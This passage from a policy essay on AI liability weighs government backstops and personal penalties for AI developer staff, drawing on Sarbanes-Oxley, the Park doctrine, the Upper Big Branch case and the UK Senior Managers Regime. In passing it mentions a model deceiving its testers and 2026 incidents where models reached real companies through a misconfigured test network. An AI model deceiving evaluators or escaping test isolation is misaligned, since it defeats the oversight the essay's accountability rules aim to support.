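A free government backstop would subsidize risk. Suppose the government promised to pay for up to $980 billion of damage above a developer's $20 billion policy, and the chance of a disaster large enough to use the full amount were 1 in 10,000 a year. The promise would cost taxpayers an average of $98 million a year, almost as much as the $100 million expected cost of the private policy. If the developer paid nothing for the backstop, neither the developer nor its insurer would save any of that $98 million by making such a disaster less likely.

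Trout would have the government charge a premium for this layer, much like his mandatory fee on large training runs, and the same uncertainty about the odds would affect it. A rough charge may still be better than none, because victims of a huge disaster would expect government help even if the government had never promised it, and developers that count on such a rescue already have a free backstop.

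## Penalties for executives and employees

The company pays the fines, damages and insurance premiums, but the people who decide to skip a safety test may lose nothing. Suppose a developer offers its product chief a $10 million bonus for releasing a model by June. The product chief skips two months of promised tests to meet the deadline, collects the bonus and takes a job elsewhere. If the state later fines the developer $1 billion, the shareholders pay.

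Executives who own shares bear only a small part of the fine. An executive with $5 billion of shares in a developer worth $1.75 trillion would lose about $2.9 million. They would lose far more in a disaster, unless they had already sold their shares.

A company that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to discipline careless staff. But a judgment-proof company has no reason to make its managers worry about the share of the harm it can't pay for, and once it is bankrupt, it has no future bonuses to withhold.

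### What the state can add

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) shows that punishing employees can help even when their company pays for all the harm. A company can withhold pay, fire employees or sue them for their assets, but the state can often collect more because people who face jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives.

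In their example, taking care costs an employee $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 percent to 1 percent, which prevents $15,000 of harm on average. The most the employer can do after an accident is withhold about $32,000 in wages. Taking care makes that loss 3 percentage points less likely, which is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee doesn't do it. If the state can also take $100,000 from the employee after an accident, taking care is worth about $4,000 and the employee does it.

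The employer has to raise wages to compensate for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because accidents are rarer. A company could therefore gain from a law that lets the state fine its employees. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the employee's fine from the company's penalty, so that the two together equal the harm. That adjustment matters little in frontier AI, where the company's penalty is usually far below the harm.

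They recommend strict liability for the company and negligence for the employee. Negligence gives an employee with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, just as it can for a judgment-proof company. It also means that nobody goes to prison if everyone complies, which spares the state the expense of imprisonment and society the loss of the prisoner's work. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) similarly treat prison as a second-best option when a person's limited assets or a legal cap makes fines too small.

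Suppose an engineer with $500,000 in savings can earn a $300,000 bonus by faking a test result, and the state catches one such case in five. A fine would have to exceed $1.5 million to deter her, which is more than she can pay. A fine that took all her savings would cost her only $100,000 on average. If she would give up $2 million to avoid a year in prison, adding a one-year sentence raises the expected cost to $500,000, which is more than the bonus.

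In 1993, Polinsky and Shavell thought that even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large corporations. Some AI founders are now worth billions, so fines many times larger than an engineer's entire wealth can still deter them.

### Existing rules and who pays

Several older laws already punish managers personally. They differ mostly in how much the authorities have to prove about what the manager knew.

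| Rule | What the authorities must show | Maximum | Can the company or its insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (US public companies) | The executive signed a financial report knowing it didn't meet the legal requirements | 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if willful | Usually not the fine, but often the legal fees |
| Pay recovery after a restatement (US listed companies) | The accounts were wrong and inflated the executive's bonus | The excess pay from the previous three years | The company can't, but executives may insure themselves |
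| Ban from running public companies (US) | Securities fraud and unfitness to serve | Life | No |
| Park doctrine (US food and drugs) | The executive had the power to prevent a violation and didn't | One year and usually $100,000 for a first offense | Often, if the executive acted in good faith |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK finance) | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | Unlimited fine and a ban | Not the fine, but legal fees are allowed |

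The last column matters because shareholders bear a manager's fine if the company repays it. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, lets a company reimburse a manager's fines and legal costs if the manager acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reason to think the conduct was illegal. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can cover costs the company is not allowed to repay. These policies usually exclude deliberate crimes, but only after a final judgment, so the insurer pays for the defense until then.

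Polinsky and Shavell would let employees buy insurance or accept reimbursement, as long as the employee's and the company's payments together equal the harm. Because the two would then pay for both the insurance and the harm, they would have reason to consider whether the security it gives the employee is worth the extra accidents it causes. If the fine is capped at $1 million, or a disaster causes a trillion dollars of harm, they would pay for only a small part of the harm. A legislature that fines AI executives should therefore prohibit reimbursement, as UK financial regulators do, but let companies pay for the executives' legal defense.

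### Fines and pay

A fine has to be very large to outweigh what a wealthy executive's shares gain from a violation. If an early release raises the share price by half a percent, an executive with $5 billion of stock gains $25 million. If the state catches one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $125 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would impose a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day on anyone who knows about an emergency order and joins the developer in violating it. At that rate, the total could pass $125 million on the 13th day. For a willful violation, a court could add a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the violation lasted only a day or two, most of the deterrence for someone that rich would have to come from the threat of prison.

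Requiring executives to return pay can take much larger sums from them. In 2007 William McGuire, former chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth, settled a case over backdated stock options for $468 million. Only $7 million of that was a civil fine, and most of the rest was pay he returned or gave up. He also accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company.

Taking back only the bonus that a violation earned is too weak a penalty, for the same reason as a fine equal to the gain. If the state catches one case in five, the product chief who skipped the tests loses an average of $2 million of the $10 million bonus. To deter the violation, the executive must stand to lose more than $50 million, which could include shares not yet received. If the company recovers the bonus only after an accident, and the chance of an accident is 2 percent, the expected loss is $200,000. A breach should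 therefore trigger pay recovery whether or not it causes an accident.

American rules for recovering executive pay apply only when a company has to correct its accounts, so a safety violation alone doesn't trigger them. Anthropic has been subject to these rules since it listed its shares in November 2026. Under them, an executive there who skipped safety tests could keep the bonus as long as the financial statements were accurate.

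Deferring pay avoids having to recover money that someone has already spent. British regulators used to make senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, but cut this to four in October 2025. If an accident caused by skipped tests is equally likely in each of the ten years after a release, a four-year deferral would cover 40 percent of such accidents. Executives would also need to keep their shares after leaving, or they could get around the rule by quitting.

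### Bans

A ban costs a person the difference between what they would have earned in the industry and what they can earn elsewhere. For a manager who earns $3 million a year at an AI developer and could earn $1 million elsewhere, a ten-year ban costs $20 million. For a founder who already has billions, a ban costs little money, but it takes away control of the company, which many founders care about more than money.

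In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's fake-accounts scandal. Such a ban also protects the public from someone likely to break the rules again. In AI, it would have to cover voting shares as well as jobs, because a banned founder with a controlling stake could appoint a friend as chief executive. A banned researcher could also move to a country that doesn't recognize the ban.

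### Signing under threat of prosecution

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports, so that they can't later claim they weren't shown the figures. Many of these executives ask their subordinates to sign similar statements, which leaves a record of who knew what.

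Proving that an executive knew a certification was false is still difficult. Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, and several testified against him, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge.

Nobody has to sign a frontier AI framework in this way. California requires the company to publish and follow one but doesn't require a named executive to vouch for it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the outside auditor would have to sign the audit and check whether the developer had given senior staff responsibility for the framework and the power to carry it out, but those staff wouldn't have to sign.

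A useful certificate would cover facts instead of predictions, because an executive can't honestly certify that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The executive could certify that staff ran every test the framework requires and that the published results are complete, and attach a list of any known exceptions. If the executive reports no exceptions and an email shows that they knew about a skipped test, prosecutors have a much simpler case than one about whether the model was safe.

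### Liability by position

Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors don't have to show that an executive knew about the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national grocery chain, when inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. He said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. He was convicted and fined $250, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't done so. An executive can escape liability by showing that prevention was impossible.

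Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, but sentences can include jail. Jack and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran Quality Egg, each got three months after salmonella in their eggs made thousands of people ill in 2010. Prosecutors didn't claim that either knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine suits duties that are simple to check, but most of the science of AI safety is not that simple. It might be fair to hold a manager responsible if nobody had disconnected a test network from the internet. But jailing the same manager because a model deceived its testers in a way no one had seen before would be punishing someone for bad luck.

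### The Upper Big Branch mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In 2015, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion, of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. Judge Irene Berger sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

The jury heard that Blankenship received daily updates on safety violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. Bill Ross, a former Massey manager, testified that he had warned Blankenship before the explosion that ignoring or deceiving inspectors could end in a fatal accident. Prosecutors could prove willfulness because Blankenship had received those reports and warnings.

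Mother Jones' *Notorious Coal Baron Don Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Prison* (2016) points out that Blankenship's conviction was explicitly not linked to the mine explosion. The law punished the conspiracy to break safety rules, so prosecutors didn't have to show that it caused the deaths. A law that punishes the violation itself would help in the same way after an AI accident, where causation may be even harder to prove.

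But the crime was only a misdemeanor, and Blankenship received the maximum sentence. PBS's *Ex-coal chief gets one year prison term for mine explosion* (2016) reports that the jury cleared him of two felony counts, including lying to investors. The investor charges carried much longer maximum sentences than the miner-safety charge. Prosecutors complained that the maximum was too short for what they called "monstrous" wrongdoing, according to Good Morning America. The judge also decided that Blankenship owed no restitution to about 100 former miners and relatives (*Ex-coal CEO sentenced to a year in prison over mine-safety conspiracy*).

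Two of Blankenship's subordinates served longer sentences than he did. Massey's head of security at the mine got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents, and a mine superintendent got 21 months. Before his trial, Blankenship won a court order requiring Massey's new owner, Alpha Natural Resources, to keep paying his legal fees. Alpha also agreed to a settlement of more than $200 million, so its shareholders paid for violations from before it bought Massey.

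The case shows that the state can convict a chief executive over safety, though doing so took more than five years. We can't tell from this case how many other executives became more careful because of it. A year in prison might frighten them more than any fine, but their chance of serving one remains very low.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had trouble working out which bankers to blame. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, committee decisions and overlapping reporting lines hid who was responsible. A parliamentary commission called the result an "accountability firewall".

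The Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, deals with this by assigning responsibility in advance. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and firms have needed a regulator's approval before appointing one. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator identifies who was in charge of that area and checks whether they took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. According to Yonge, Howse and Harding, in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*, the government first planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

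Most evidence on the regime's effects comes from people who work under it. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported a "meaningful and tangible change" in culture and attitudes toward risk, but less evidence of change among more junior staff, according to Mondaq. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), which helps run the regime, evaluated it using a survey of 140 firms and their managers, interviews, and its own supervisors' views. None of these respondents is neutral, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much bankers would have changed without the regime. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concludes that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice.

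UK regulators have punished few people under the Senior Managers Regime, and the fines have been modest. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed computer migration. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. Abarca's case is probably the most like an AI safety violation, since the regulator punished him for failing to check properly that a supplier was ready to run a complicated system.

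The UK government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) keeps personal responsibility for senior managers but removes the legal requirement for firms to certify more junior staff every year. Firms had complained that the requirement meant thousands of assessments with little benefit. Some of those consulted warned that naming too few senior managers could leave gaps in responsibility, particularly in complex or international firms.

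In October 2026, UK regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people, which would save an estimated £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). That is about £1,650 per person a year. They also proposed letting firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. Lawyers told Law360 that this could let unsuitable people in (*FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*).

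An AI law could copy the statements of responsibility and leave out mass certification. A frontier developer might need to name ten or twenty people, which would cost far less than certifying every engineer.

### Who answers for what at an AI developer

Responsibility for a release is usually shared. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and a board committee oversees the process. After an accident, each could blame one of the others.

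Polinsky and Shavell note that it takes a larger penalty to deter employees who expect their share of a team's blame to be hard to establish. If unclear responsibility cuts the state's chance of successfully penalizing a manager from one in five to one in ten, the right fine doubles. Naming the responsible people in advance may be a much cheaper way to get the same deterrence. This table shows one possible division of responsibility.

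| Person | Responsibility | Punishable conduct | Suitable sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Reporting test results accurately | Faking or hiding a result | Dismissal and a ban, or prosecution in serious cases |
| Safety chief | Running the tests and listing exceptions | Signing a list known to be false | Loss of deferred pay, a ban or prison |
| Chief executive | Deciding on release and funding the tests | Knowingly overriding a required safeguard | A fine based on the gain in share value, loss of deferred pay, a ban or prison |
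| Board member | Checking that the system works | Ignoring clear warnings | Fine and removal |

In the 2026 break-ins, for example, models reached real companies because somebody had misconfigured a test. If the law punished only the engineer who set up the network, managers would have little reason to pay for a second check. A named executive in charge of isolating dangerous tests would have to explain why one person's mistake was enough to cause the break-in.

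The safety chief who signs may not have the power to delay a release, so whoever can overrule the safety chief should sign too. Otherwise, a company could hire someone to take the blame.

### Objections and replies

#### Scapegoats

Companies may blame a junior employee to protect their leaders, and prosecutors may accept this because junior employees are easier to convict. The longer sentences for Blankenship's subordinates are some evidence of this, although obstructing an investigation is a serious crime in itself. Assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong makes it harder to shift blame downward. A company that discovers a violation may still have reasons to cover for its staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company liable for everything its employees do can increase its own penalties by investigating them.

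#### Concealment

People who fear punishment hide mistakes, and AI developers need to hear about mistakes quickly. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test network open should ask for help at once rather than call a lawyer.

Aviation addresses this by being more lenient with people who report violations. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could protect staff who promptly report their own honest errors while keeping penalties for lies. It should probably cover accidents too, at least for the first person to report one, because the developer may have only hours to contain a model.

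Whistleblower protection makes concealment riskier, and it matters more when penalties are personal, because managers who could go to prison have a stronger motive to silence their staff. California's frontier AI law bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding federal standards, but they listed whistleblower protection as a further measure, not as one of their minimum demands.

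#### Careful people leaving

Six months after the UK regime began, banks reported less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behavior by people already in them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). The people most worried about liability may also be the most careful, so an AI company could lose a good safety chief and replace her with someone more willing to take risks.

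Higher pay can partly compensate managers for the risk of being wrongly penalized. If courts wrongly fined 1 in 50 careful managers $5 million, a careful manager would need about $100,000 in extra pay to accept the risk, or more if they dislike risk. A leading developer can afford that, but a wrongful prison sentence is much harder to compensate for. Polinsky and Shavell warn that legal errors can make employees too cautious or drive them away from useful work altogether, though some of that caution would be welcome in a company rushing to release a dangerous model.

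#### Uncertain science

Experts disagree about which tests a model needs, so a court could punish a manager for a judgment that looked reasonable at the time. Reserving prison for knowing violations mostly solves this problem, because a manager doesn't need to settle a scientific dispute to know that deleting a test result or defying a government order to shut down a model is wrong. Managers who made honest errors of judgment would face at most a civil fine or loss of pay, and only if they hadn't taken reasonable steps.

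Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge gives executives a reason to stay ignorant. A chief executive could tell staff not to send bad news in writing, and prosecutors might then be unable to prove what the executive knew. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but they still need evidence that the executive did so. A signed certificate helps because the executive has to ask about missing tests before signing or risk making an unsupported statement. A legislature could also make it an offense to sign without asking, punishable by a fine and a ban, and reserve prison for executives who knew the answer.
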